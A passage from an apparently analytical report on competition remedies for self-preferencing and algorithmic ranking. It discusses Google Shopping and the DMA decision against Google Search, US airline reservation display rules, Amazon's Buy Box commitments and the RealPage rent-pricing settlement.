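The growth shows that the auction is open and that many firms find it worth joining, but not how much business they get from it. A firm can count towards the 1,550 by placing adverts for merchants even if hardly anyone visits its own comparison site.

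Rivals' shares of the adverts and clicks in the box don't show whether their own sites are gaining visitors. If rivals place half the adverts and get half the clicks, they have reached parity with Google by either measure. But if nearly all those clicks lead to merchants' sites, the rivals' own sites may get little more traffic than before. In November 2019 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told a conference in Lisbon that rivals were appearing in the box and that merchants might be getting more clicks, but that she still did not see much traffic going to competing comparison services.

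The Commission never formally decided whether Google had complied with the order. Google treats the lack of intervention as a sign that the remedy worked, but an authority may have other reasons not to intervene, such as a shortage of staff or uncertainty about winning in court.

Comparison services took the question to national courts instead. The Swedish service PriceRunner, which the payments company Klarna now owns, claimed damages for lost traffic in Britain, Denmark and Sweden. For the years covered by the Commission's decision, it could rely on the finding that Google had broken the law. For the later period, up to 31 December 2023, it had to prove the abuse itself, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Klarna awarded some $2 billion for Google Shopping abuse* (2026).

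On 1 July 2026 the Patent and Market Court in Stockholm ruled that Google's 2017 changes had never ended the abuse. It awarded PriceRunner £950 million for the British market, 675 million Danish kroner for Denmark and 1,142 million Swedish kronor for Sweden, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 950 million pounds as court finds shopping abuse never stopped* (2026). The total is roughly €1.3 billion before interest. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* (2026) notes that this was the largest competition damages award in Swedish history, but only about a quarter of what PriceRunner had claimed. PYMNTS reported that Google plans to appeal.

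The German comparison service Idealo made the same argument in Berlin, claiming that the abuse had continued until 2023 (Wolters Kluwer, *Google Shopping v Idealo*). The law firm Hausfeld also concludes, in *Google's (Non-) Compliance*, that the remedy falls short of what the Commission ordered. Hausfeld represents claimants in the British damages case before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, so it is hardly neutral. Google still maintained in June 2026 that the remedy had ended the abuse (Janes, 2026, *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*).

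The Stockholm judgment, which came just over nine years after the order, is the most serious evidence against the remedy, though a higher court may change it. The Commission had not published a measurable target, such as a share of visits to comparison sites, so each side could choose the figures that suited it. A target would also have been flawed, because a comparison site can lose visitors by being worse than its competitors. But the Commission could at least have decided in advance whether it wanted to restore traffic to comparison sites or only to give them equal access to a box.

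### From an order to a standing duty

The DMA turned the equal-treatment principle of 2017 into a general rule. Article 6(5) bans platforms from favouring their own services and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. The rule has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024.

Google reported its compliance measures to the Commission that same day. It had removed its flights unit from the results page, and links to Google Maps from some results. It also offered comparison sites a larger, more detailed "rich result". The Commission opened an investigation on 25 March. In its second annual report, in March 2025, Google maintained that the measures complied and confirmed that it had not changed them further, according to the European Commission's eventual decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026). It took the same position in its third report, in March 2026.

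The Commission and Google met ten times about the case between April 2024 and July 2025. The DMA sets a 12-month timeline for such decisions, but this one took nearly 28 months. According to *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026), regulators reportedly gave Google more time to propose solutions, and EU officials denied that concern about the American reaction affected the timing.

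On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken Article 6(5). To reach that finding, it had to show that:

- Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine, or additional to it, and displays it in or beside the search results;
- third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks there; and
- Google treats its own service more favourably.

Unlike the Korea Fair Trade Commission in the Naver Shopping case, it didn't have to prove a risk to competition or an intent to restrict it.

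### When a search result becomes a separate service

Most of the legal argument was about what counts as a distinct service. A search engine may show its own search results. If a list of hotels with prices and photographs is just a detailed search result, Article 6(5) doesn't require Google to offer anyone else the same display, but if the list is a hotel comparison service, Google has to treat competing comparison services the same as its own.

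Long before the decision, Crofts and Hirst (2025) warned in *EU swipe at Google Search broadens net over ‘distinct’ services* that it would be hard to say which services were distinct, beyond Google-branded ones.

PPC Land, which describes the 153-page decision, reports two ways the Commission drew the line. One depends on what users can do with the results. When people are looking for something to buy or book, a group of results becomes a separate service if they can filter and compare competing offers on the results page. Google's hotel unit, for instance, had a map that users could zoom and filter, a calendar and a selector for up to six guests. When people are looking for information or entertainment, the results become a separate service if people can do something on the page unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase or playing a game.

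The other depends on where the content comes from. EU law defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites. If Google fills a unit from a pool of sources it has chosen in advance, the unit falls outside that definition whatever users can do with it. The Commission applied this reasoning to Google's sports results, which rely mainly on data licensed from particular suppliers. It reached a similar conclusion about games such as solitaire, which Google programs itself.

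On this basis, the Commission identified nine services. Six help people buy, book or find things: Google Maps and the services for products, flights, trains, lodging and local places. The other three offer translation, sports information and games.

Google answered that the Commission's idea of a search engine was too narrow. EU law allows search results in any format, including direct answers. Google argued that the phrase about searching all websites sets a minimum condition for being a search engine and doesn't limit what one may show. Search engines also use licensed data and direct feeds because crawling the web can miss pages or return outdated information. Google said that if the Commission thought people used these units for a different purpose from search, it should have produced evidence of what users expect.

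The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but judged a unit's purpose by what it does, not by surveys. One practical argument for this is that, after years of seeing hotel prices in Google's results, many people probably think of them as part of search, so relying on surveys might let Google benefit from having put them there.

Google's objection is stronger against the reasoning about sources. A licence is a sensible way to get accurate football scores, and a reader does the same thing whether Google licensed the score or found it by crawling. The rule also gives a search engine a reason to prefer crawled data even when licensed data is better. But Google can keep a unit that counts as a separate service, as long as similar services from other firms get the same treatment.

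### How Google's services got better treatment

Google had argued that its 2024 changes made up for the prominence of its own units. The Commission compared what Google and rival comparison sites got. A comparison site could have a rich result, an enhanced box within the ordinary results. Google's product unit also opened a preview page with availability, prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies, and it linked to more offers from merchants. Google also had a dedicated Products tab at the top of the page, and no rival had its own tab.

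Google Maps kept a similar advantage. Google had removed some links to Maps, but buttons for directions, addresses and restaurant reservations still opened the Google Maps domain. Competing hotel and local search services had no comparable link from the results page to their own interactive maps.

The finding on products covers paid product adverts as well as free listings, so it applies to the box that Google opened to rivals in 2017. According to PPC Land, the decision records that only comparison services can bid for places there and that the adverts come from a pool of partners defined by Google. PPC Land interprets the reasoning to mean that Google does not treat others equally if they have to become its partners to get the same prominence. A rival could therefore bid in the auction on the same terms as Google's own unit and still not receive equal treatment under the DMA.

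### A small fine and a larger threat

The Commission fined Google €460 million for the search violation and €430 million in a separate decision about its app store. The search fine was roughly 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €356.5 billion. The legal maximum was 10%, or about €35.6 billion.

The fine was low partly because this was one of the first decisions under the DMA. Google had argued that there should be no fine because the case was so novel. The Commission replied that Google "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rule. It pointed to the clear wording of Article 6(5) and to a June 2024 submission in which Google had suggested resolving the concerns by removing designs that seemed to benefit its separate services.

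The order to stop probably matters more to Google than the fine. The company had 60 days from notification to end the violation and explain how. If that period began on the day of the decision, the deadline is 21 September 2026. Google must also avoid any conduct with an equivalent aim or effect, so it can't bring the old advantage back in another form.

If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. On Alphabet's 2025 figures, that is about €49 million a day:

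€356.5 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €49 million

At that rate, the penalties would exceed the original fine within ten days. Before imposing them, however, the Commission has to take another decision, on whether Google's new design is good enough.

As in 2017, the Commission left the design to Google. The company may give similar third-party services the same prominence as its own, remove that prominence from its own services, or choose something in between. Each option legally counts as equal treatment, but their effects are very different. If Google gives competing hotel sites the same map, filters and prices as its own service, users have more choice. Removing those features from its own service leaves nobody with an advantage but makes the results page less useful.

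The Commission could have been more specific. A week earlier, it had adopted two DMA decisions specifying what Google must do to open Android to other firms' AI software and share search data with rivals.

### Who is responsible for a worse results page

Google rejected the search decision on the day it appeared. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued that compliance would force the company to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, and blamed a small group of self-serving complainants.

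Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer who specialises in DMA cases, had already disputed this argument when Google made it in 2025. He wrote that nothing in the DMA requires Google to remove direct links to hotels or push them down the page. He argued that Google had chosen a design that set hotels and airlines against comparison sites, then blamed the law for the result. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reports both positions and notes that the Commission did not order the removal of any feature.

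Höppner is right about the text of the order, but Google's options are not all equally practical. To keep a hotel unit with live prices, Google would have to give competing services an equivalent display. Space at the top of a results page is limited, and some rivals may not supply data good enough to fill it. Google would also lose part of its advantage, which is presumably why it finds removing the unit more attractive than anyone else does.

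### What the earlier changes did to hotels

In November 2024, Google tested the most extreme form of removal by replacing its hotel features with a plain list of links ("ten blue links") for some hotel searches in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. According to Google's published results, summarised by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), people were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels and gave up more often. Traffic to hotels fell by more than 10%, while traffic to booking and comparison sites stayed largely flat.

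If these results are accurate, removing Google's own features did not send more visitors to the comparison sites that had complained about them. Hotels lost traffic, and hardly anyone gained. But the test compared the existing page only with the plainest possible alternative, so it can't show what would have happened if Google had kept the features and let rivals use them too.

The hospitality technology company Mirai studied Google's changes across the area covered by the DMA. It found that clicks to hotels fell by 30% and direct bookings by 36%, compared with markets outside the area. This comparison should remove the effects of seasonal changes and other trends that affected hotels everywhere, but the results could still be misleading if European travel demand changed for other reasons at the same time.

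If both figures cover the same hotels, bookings fell by more than clicks did, so the remaining visitors were also less likely to book:

0.64 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.91

That is about 9% fewer bookings per click, possibly because people who used to see a price and availability before clicking now arrived at the hotel's site without knowing either.

Hotels therefore seem to have lost out, as Google says. But we can't tell from this whether a different design could have complied without hurting them, or conclude that they were better off depending on Google. A study by HOTREC, the European hospitality association, found that hotels' use of Google rose from 37% in 2013 to 80% in 2023, which helps explain why they could lose so many bookings when one results page changed.

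The evidence on flights is weaker. Travel firms that want stricter enforcement point out that Google Flights reached a 22.2% market share in Germany over the same period. Without comparable figures from earlier years or from countries outside the EU, we can't tell from this whether Google's changes helped or hurt airlines.

Google has also relied on a survey of 5,000 European consumers by the research firm Nextrade. 60% reported having to search for longer than before the DMA, and 42% of frequent travellers found flight and hotel results less helpful. The survey is consistent with the test results, which are better evidence because people may not remember accurately how long a search took two years ago.

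### The September 2026 redesign

Google introduced its new European results page on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before the deadline. For a hotel search, the page now highlights one specialised search service, such as Booking.com or Expedia, at the top. Two more follow with fewer details, then a row of individual hotels without some of the earlier features, such as live prices. Foo reports in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that airlines and restaurants get similar treatment. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* that Google also added separate units for suppliers in hotel, flight, transport and product searches.

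The accounts differ on prices. A search consultant quoted by Search Engine Roundtable describes a new hotel unit that shows prices and links to hotels' own websites. Google may have removed live prices from some units and kept other prices elsewhere. Another user found that clicking the hotel map no longer opened Google Maps, which fits the Commission's objection to such links.

The new design gives comparison services the best positions on the page and suppliers such as hotels less prominent ones, though it does not fully copy Google's old features for its rivals. This may help comparison sites much more than the 2024 test did, since that test gave them no new prominence. But Google's algorithm still determines which service gets the large place at the top and which get the smaller places below. If position matters as much here as it did in the Google Shopping investigation, the service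 in first place will probably get most of the benefit.

Google called the redesign the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. It had tested the changes with millions of European users and said those users were highly dissatisfied because they had to retype their queries to find what they wanted. It also expects further losses for hotels and other suppliers, and says its earlier DMA changes already cut their free, direct booking traffic by 30%.

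Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that the warning may be fair, but every figure behind it comes from Google. The company also chose which design to test and which results to publish. To find out whether a less damaging design was possible, someone would have to compare several compliant designs on the same measures, including user satisfaction and traffic to both hotels and comparison sites. Google has the data and means to do this, but little reason to publish a result that weakens its case against the law.

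Search Engine Roundtable also objects that Google treats extra searches and lost traffic to websites as signs of poor quality here, even though its AI-generated answers also reduce traffic to websites and lead people to search more. The objection is partly fair. A simple count of searches can't show whether someone searched again out of interest or because the first attempt failed.

### What the Commission still has to decide

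In July the Commission had described Google's proposals for free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress towards compliance", according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It was still assessing proposals for shopping adverts and for content such as sports results. The Commission cautiously supported the direction of Google's proposals but had not found that Google complied. CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published the same day, said it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice.

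The decision also leaves out AI Overviews (Google's AI-generated summaries above search results) and AI Mode (its conversational version of search). Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission was still discussing these proposals in July. Applying the principles could be difficult because, under the reasoning about sources, an AI-generated answer that draws mainly on licensed content might count as a separate service, while a similar answer that draws on the open web might not, even if users can't tell the difference.

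Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. The appeals it confirmed in September concern the orders on Android and search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) also refers to the data-sharing order, so it is unclear whether Google has challenged the search decision. An appeal would not suspend Google's duty to comply.

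## Ordering changes to ranking criteria, data and display

With Google, the European Commission stated a principle and let the company decide how to implement it. An authority can also order changes to a particular part of the system, for example by banning a signal, cutting off a source of data or requiring something new on the page. US regulators did this with airline reservation screens in 1984, and the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did it with Amazon almost forty years later.

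### Airline reservation screens

In the early 1980s, US travel agents looked up and booked flights through computer reservations systems owned by airlines, such as United's Apollo and American's Sabre. According to GAO's *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems*, a 1986 report by Congress's auditors, biased screens listed the owner's flights first, which led agents to book more passengers on those flights.

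The top position was valuable because a screen showed only about seven lines of flights at a time. As late as 1997, travel agencies sold about 70% of all airline tickets, and each office relied mostly on one system, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). Few airlines could realistically leave a system that treated them badly, because they would have lost bookings from the agencies that used it.

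The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, adopted rules against this in 1984. A system could no longer use an airline's identity to select or rank flights. It had to apply its criteria to every airline in the same way and disclose them on request. The Board set some specific requirements, such as a minimum number of connecting airports to consider, but did not prescribe a general ranking formula.

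The ban on using carrier identity to rank flights is easy to check. An inspector can swap the airline names on two flights, run the search again and see whether the order changes. But this test would have missed much of what the owners did next.

### How the bias moved

The 1984 rules covered only each system's principal display, so some systems added biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, got the systems to agree to stop and then banned the practice in 1992.

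Criteria that didn't mention any airline but suited the system owner's network were harder to deal with. American once asked the Department to reduce the use of elapsed time (the length of the whole journey) in other companies' systems. Internal documents showed that American's flights tended to rank lower under this criterion.

Apollo's ranking did not depend on which airline operated a flight, but it relied heavily on how close the departure was to the time the traveller had requested. Suppose someone wants to leave at 9:00. A one-stop flight with no change of plane leaves at 9:40 and takes four hours. A connecting service that requires changing planes leaves at 9:10 and takes five and a half. Apollo's approach favours the connection, although it arrives an hour later. United and US Airways, Apollo's main American owners, sold many such connections through their hubs. Alaska Airlines and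 Midwest Express, which had no hub-and-spoke networks, complained that agents had trouble finding their flights.

Frontier Airlines had a similar complaint about Denver. Apollo ranked connections on a single airline above connections between two, and travellers generally prefer them. But Apollo also counted partners that shared a flight code as one airline. A connection to a United flight from a commuter airline's turboprop flying under United's code therefore got a better position than one from a Frontier jet.

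In 1992, the Department of Transportation declined to make systems prove that their criteria met consumers' demands, partly because it did not want to second-guess every ranking decision. In 1997 it adopted two narrower rules. Each system had to offer at least one display that did not give preference to all single-airline connections. Every display had to either use elapsed time as a significant factor in selecting flights or rank single-plane flights above connections. The Department postponed a broader proposal that all display criteria be rationally related to what consumers want.

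Regulators took 13 years to go from banning the obvious signal to regulating two of its substitutes. The Department acted on complaints from airlines that knew their own schedules well enough to notice when a worse flight ranked above theirs. A small seller on a large marketplace would find it much harder to notice when a worse product ranked above its own.

Owners also had advantages that no ranking rule could remove. GAO later noted that a system often shared hardware and software with its owner's internal reservation system, which could make the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book. The Department of Transportation (1988) studied a "halo effect", the extra revenue an airline earned from its relationship with the agencies that used its system. An owner's high share of bookings after 1984 therefore doesn't prove that its ranking was still biased.

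### Why the rules ended

The rules had an expiry date, so the government had to review them. By the time it did, every US airline that had controlled a system had sold its stake. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, and they could withhold their online discount fares from a system to bargain for lower fees. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules lapse on 31 January 2004.

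The Department kept the ban on display bias until 31 July because it thought the systems might well bias their displays if the ban ended at once. Even a system that no airline owned could sell airlines better positions. The Department said it would watch for this and could still bring cases under its general powers. It ended the rules mainly because the owners' conflict of interest had gone, though it did not find that the risk of bias had gone.

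In Europe, British Airways complained that Sabre always favored routing passengers via American, even when British Airways had more convenient flights. The two sides settled in 1988, and American adjusted Sabre to remove the bias, according to a news report in the archive Papers Past. The European Community adopted a code of conduct for reservation systems in 1989 and replaced it in 2009. The 2009 code bans ranking criteria that relate "directly or indirectly" to an airline's identity. A regulator can use the word "indirectly" to argue against criteria like Apollo's, but someone still has to show that a neutral-looking criterion is a substitute for the airline's name.

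### The same criteria for every seller

Amazon's commitments became binding in the EU in December 2022 and in the UK in November 2023. Like the airline rules, they ban discrimination in ranking, but they cover more of the system.

| Commitment | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Equal criteria and weights for the Buy Box, ignoring Prime status | Until mid-2028, except in Italy | Until 20 June 2028 |
| A second offer on the product page | Until mid-2030, except in Italy | None |
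| No use of sellers' non-public data in Amazon's retail decisions | Until mid-2028 | Until 20 June 2028 |
| Sellers' freedom to negotiate delivery rates for Prime orders | Until mid-2030, except in Italy | Until 20 June 2028 |

Amazon promised to choose the Buy Box winner by "objectively verifiable, non-discriminatory" criteria and to weight them the same for its own offers as for other sellers' offers. The promise covers the test that decides which sellers qualify, the filters that remove offers and the algorithm that picks the winner.

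The Competition and Markets Authority interprets it as also excluding estimates that unfairly favour Amazon and data skewed by how Amazon collected them. Amazon therefore could not return to assuming a perfect rating for itself. One respondent to the British consultation claimed that Amazon deletes negative delivery reviews for orders it fulfils. If so, a score based on those reviews would favour Amazon's warehouses even though the formula treats every review alike. An inspector could compare how often Amazon deletes negative delivery reviews for sellers who use its warehouses and for those who do not.

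Amazon may screen outside sellers for fraud without applying the same screen to itself. It has to justify each factor the screen uses and give the monitoring trustee the full list. It doesn't have to tell sellers why they failed, because that could help dishonest sellers get around the screen. An inspector could track sellers who failed but continued to sell outside the Buy Box. If they cheated customers no more often than sellers who passed, the screen would be hard to justify.

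Weights that apply equally to every seller can still give one an advantage. In the kettle example at the start, swapping the weights on price and delivery changed the winner, even though the formula treated both sellers the same. The authority accepted that criteria may reward Amazon's strengths, as long as every seller can compete on them fairly. The problem that airline regulators had with Apollo could therefore arise here too. To check for it, an inspector would need the history of changes to the weights, with test results showing how each change affected customers and Amazon Retail's share of wins.

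The filters need a separate check. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026) says that when a reputable competing store sells a product for less than an offer on Amazon, that offer can't appear in the Buy Box or as the second offer. Amazon says this filter ignores the seller's own prices on other sites. Suppose an outside store sells a lamp for €19. Amazon Retail matches that price, while an independent seller with faster delivery stays at €20. The filter removes the independent offer before the algorithm can consider its delivery time. That may be good for shoppers who care most about price, but it also rewards whoever can track and match outside prices fastest. An inspector could count how many offers the filter removes from Amazon Retail and from independent sellers, and check that it removes Amazon's own offers when they cost more than the outside price.

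### Taking Prime out of the score

Amazon also promised, in both the EU and the UK, not to use Prime eligibility or the Prime label as criteria for choosing the Buy Box winner. An inspector can test compliance by rerunning past Buy Box selections with one offer's Prime status reversed and everything else unchanged. If the winner changes in any of these reruns, Prime status still affects the selection.

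Respondents in Britain worried that Amazon would replace Prime status with a proxy for it, such as delivery speed or the distance between the seller and the customer. The Competition and Markets Authority replied that the commitments forbid proxies, but that delivery speed isn't necessarily one. Distance is more likely to be one. Suppose two sellers are equally reliable and promise the same delivery date, but one ships from an Amazon warehouse 10 miles away and the other from its own warehouse 100 miles away. If the nearer offer scores higher, the ranking rewards something other than the service the customer gets.

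Even removing Prime from the score entirely may not help sellers outside the programme much. Prime subscribers accounted for over 80% of the value of sales on Amazon's UK site in 2021, and they are likely to prefer offers with free, fast delivery however the algorithm ranks them. The European Commission also found that subscribers could turn on a filter that limited the Buy Box to Prime-eligible offers. When shoppers used this filter, the conditions for sellers to join Prime mattered more than Prime's weight in the score.

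The EU commitments also cover the conditions for Prime. Amazon has to apply the same conditions to all sellers and make them available. Sellers can choose their own carriers, and those carriers can contact customers directly, as Amazon's own delivery service can. The British authority dropped some Prime-related parts of its investigation. On Prime, it secured only a right for sellers to negotiate rates with approved carriers. At the time this added Evri and DPD, since sellers could already negotiate with Royal Mail.

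### A second offer on the page

In the EU, Amazon also has to show a competing offer next to the Buy Box winner when one differs enough in price or delivery. Both offers must show the same kind of information and be equally easy to buy. Respondents found the first design uninviting, so Amazon changed its colours and position. Some purchasing programmes, such as subscriptions for repeat deliveries, are exempt, but Amazon has to keep the trustee informed of their growth.

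The display requirement is the easiest part to inspect from outside. Anyone can visit a sample of product pages, compare the full list of offers with the two that Amazon displays, and record whether those two have the same buttons and information. An inspector with internal access could also see how often shoppers choose the second offer and how many eligible offers Amazon judged too similar to show.

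That last figure matters because the second offer doesn't help an independent seller who matches Amazon's offer. Suppose Amazon wins the Buy Box at €20 with next-day delivery. A seller who charges €18 and delivers in three days can appear beside it, but one who also charges €20 for next-day delivery can't. The Commission's most striking evidence was that Amazon usually won even against equal offers. Only the promise of equal criteria can help the sellers who lost those contests.

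There was also reason to doubt that shoppers would notice the second offer. In 2020 Amazon had introduced a new way of displaying competing offers, and the European Commission found that it increased neither their visibility nor their share of sales. The second offer is probably more noticeable because it appears on the product page itself.

The Competition and Markets Authority considered asking Amazon to show a second offer in case it did not follow the equal criteria perfectly. It decided against this because it expected to be able to tell whether Amazon was complying. That expectation seems optimistic, given how many inputs an inspector has to trace. A visible second offer can help shoppers even when nobody has detected that the algorithm made a bad choice.

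It is also unclear how much Amazon gave up. GeekWire's *How Amazon is changing the Buy Box in Europe* reports an anonymous former manager's claim that Amazon had been considering the change since 2018 and would probably have made it anyway.

### No published measure of the effect

There appears to be no published estimate of how the second offer or the equal criteria changed who wins sales or what shoppers pay. Amazon's 2026 compliance report confirms that the second offer is still in use, but that doesn't show whether anyone buys it. Amazon has to report to the Commission how often the second offer appears and how shoppers respond. In Britain, a respondent asked for regular publication of the share of Buy Boxes won by Amazon and by sellers who use its warehouses. The authority refused, saying that publication would not help it or the trustee check compliance. That may be true, but without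 those figures sellers and researchers can't judge whether the remedy worked.

In its statement on the EU commitments, Amazon said it would "continue" to use non-discriminatory criteria, so in its view there was no bias to remove. This makes a before-and-after comparison more important, because a fall in Amazon Retail's win rate against equal offers would be evidence that something had changed.

The timing of the commitments could help separate their effects. Both allowed six months for implementation, so the EU changes were due by about June 2023 and the British ones by May 2024. If the British changes took effect only at the deadline, the change in win rates on the UK site would show the effect of equal criteria without a second offer. Comparing later results in Germany and Britain might then show what the second offer added.

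This comparison has two weaknesses. The European Commission found that Amazon used largely the same automated systems on all its European sites, so Amazon may have changed the British algorithm early. The DMA also began to apply to Amazon's EU marketplace in March 2024, and Amazon says its measures for displaying offers under that law build on the 2022 commitments. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), its first review of the DMA, cautions that some of the law's effects cannot yet be fully observed.

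### The ban on using sellers' data

Amazon sees what outside sellers charge, how much they sell and how many people look at their offers. The European Commission suspected that Amazon Retail used this information to decide which products to sell, what to charge, how much to stock and which suppliers to approach. In many product categories, Amazon Retail took 50% to 90% of sales while offering only 2% to 15% of the products. This is consistent with Amazon Retail picking products that outside sellers had already shown to be popular, but a large retailer might also find the bestsellers from its own data.

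Amazon promised to stop using sellers' non-public data for its competing retail business. The ban covers employees and automated systems, and applies even to aggregated or anonymised data. Amazon can still use the data to run the marketplace, for instance to detect fraud or improve product search, as long as this doesn't put sellers at a disadvantage to Amazon Retail. It can also use data that it shares with sellers free of charge and in an equivalent form.

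The British version of the ban lists the retail decisions it covers, from adding products to setting prices. Marketing isn't on the list because the authority had not identified a concern about it. The ban also doesn't stop Amazon from using British sellers' data in its stores abroad.

For automated decisions, an inspector can test the system directly. Suppose Amazon's ordering software forecasts that its retail arm will sell 500 kettles next week. The inspector copies the software, replaces the outside sellers' sales figures with false ones and changes nothing else. If the forecast falls to 460, the software is still using those figures. If it stays at 500, the software is not using the sellers' current figures, but a model that Amazon trained on sellers' data before the ban may still reflect that data. The inspector therefore also needs a record of what data Amazon used to train each model,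 and when.

Decisions by employees are much harder to check. If a manager opens a file of sellers' sales on Monday and approaches one of those sellers' suppliers on Thursday, an access log can show that this happened, but not whether the file influenced the decision.

When the Commission asked third parties about the proposed commitments in a market test, some raised this problem. They wanted controls on who could access the data, or technical separation of the data sets. If the retail arm could not open sellers' data at all, an inspector would only have to check the barrier instead of working out why each manager made each decision.

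The Commission partly accepted the point. The final commitments require Amazon to audit and monitor its retail arm's access through "technical and/or manual" mechanisms, but they do not require separate data sets. In Britain, four respondents said it would be difficult or impossible to prove what Amazon did with data it controlled. Others wanted Amazon to run its retail and marketplace businesses separately, or to split them up. The Competition and Markets Authority considered audits and an independent trustee sufficient. It left the detailed data policies until after it had accepted the commitments, so respondents could not comment on those policies.

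The objection seems right about employees. Amazon needs the data to run its marketplace, but that doesn't explain why its retail staff should have access to it. Separation matters less for automated systems, because an inspector can trace and test their inputs, provided Amazon discloses all of them.

### Italy's order

The EU commitments on the Buy Box and Prime exclude Italy because its competition authority had already imposed its own remedy (SCL, *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller*). Unlike the commitments, the Italian order of 2021 came with a finding of abuse and a fine.

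The authority ordered Amazon to give Prime's sales benefits and visibility to every seller who could meet fair delivery standards, and to publish those standards. After a year, Amazon also had to stop negotiating carriers' rates on behalf of sellers who did not use its fulfilment service. Amazon could bargain over commitments, but it could only challenge these terms in court. The order was otherwise narrower. It dealt mainly with the link between Amazon's marketplace and its delivery business and did not require a second offer.

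Published standards also give an inspector a clear test. If a seller's delivery records meet the standards but its offers lack the Prime label, Amazon has to explain why. Both the inspector and the seller can ask for that explanation without seeing the ranking algorithm.

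## Ordering limits on pricing algorithms

The orders on airline screens and the Buy Box affected which offer a customer saw first. Authorities have also tried to control how software sets or limits prices. The US Justice Department restricted the data that RealPage may use to recommend rents, and Germany's competition authority banned the price caps that Amazon's algorithms set for outside sellers. The FTC's case against Amazon also covers Project Nessie, an algorithm that allegedly looked for products whose prices competitors would raise if Amazon raised its own.

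### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage is the largest US provider of commercial software for pricing flats in ordinary apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement with RealPage to the public, describes how two of the company's products used landlords' private records to recommend rents to competing landlords. The records covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage updated its data every night, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition. The data included the rent tenants actually paid after discounts, which a competitor couldn't learn from an advert.

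One of the products, AI Revenue Management, uses three predictive models. The first estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat at a particular property. The other two estimate how likely an existing tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand at the property and recommend a rent for each type of flat.

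Rules called guardrails could override the result. The software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data, and it could recommend a rent above the ceiling but never below the floor. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent for a type of flat once the planned number had been let.

Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the American Antitrust Institute notes that RealPage made this slow and difficult and encouraged them to let the software accept recommendations automatically.

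The Justice Department drew its evidence of the system's goal partly from this design, because a hard floor and a soft ceiling favour higher rents whatever the models predict. The department alleged that RealPage and landlords knew the software would move their prices together, and quoted them as saying that "a rising tide" lifts all ships. It also alleged, in the complaint reprinted by the Federal Register (2026), that the software discouraged discounts and used competitors' data to manage when leases expired.

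No court has tested these allegations at trial. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and maintains that its data pushed rents lower, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). This is possible in some cases. If a competitor advertises a flat at $1,500 a month but privately offers one month free, the tenant pays an average of $1,375 over the year. Software that uses only the advertised rent will overestimate what the competitor charges. But when landlords have access to the real figures, they also learn how far the others are willing to cut, which makes it less risky to keep rents high.

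### What RealPage agreed to change

The settlement, proposed on 24 November 2025, sets different limits on the data used at run time and in training. At run time, when the software recommends a rent for a particular property, it may use only public information and the private data of that property's owner. In training, when RealPage builds the models, it may still use other landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. RealPage may treat a lease as inactive after 16 months, because only about 7% of US leases run longer than a year.

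The judgment also restricts what the models can learn about particular places. The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities, so they can learn how tenants in Texas respond to a higher rent but not how tenants in Austin do. The Justice Department considered state-level distinctions safe because states tend to be larger than the local markets in which landlords compete. Future models that use private data may not distinguish between any places within the country. The judgment mostly bars the use of actual rents, even in training, except in the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

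The run-time limits have exceptions. If a property has less than two years of its own records, its owner may borrow data from another owner's property, but only when the borrower has nothing comparable and the other property is in a different metropolitan area. Competing owners in the same area can't borrow the same data. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024, but it can't conduct new ones.

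RealPage also had to redesign several features. Each landlord must now choose the settings for automatic acceptance, and RealPage can't require or reward acceptance. The software can't artificially reduce the number of flats a landlord aims to let, which would push up the recommended rent. Limits on price changes must be symmetrical. For example, if a landlord lets recommendations exceed a $1,500 ceiling by 5%, up to $1,575, the software must also let them fall 5% below a $1,200 floor, to $1,140.

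These terms last seven years, but the government can end them after four. A monitor will check compliance for at least the first three years, and the government can inspect the software's code. If the government decides within five years that the judgment has not fully fixed the problem, it can seek further measures.

### Would rents still move together?

The American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department to clarify the terms before the court approved them. Its first concern was the definition of "subject property", which determines the scope of the ban on using other landlords' data at run time. If the phrase means only the property whose rent the software is calculating, the ban covers every other owner's private data. If it means all the properties that use the software, the ban covers only data from landlords who aren't clients, and RealPage could keep using its clients' private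 data to calculate each other's rents.

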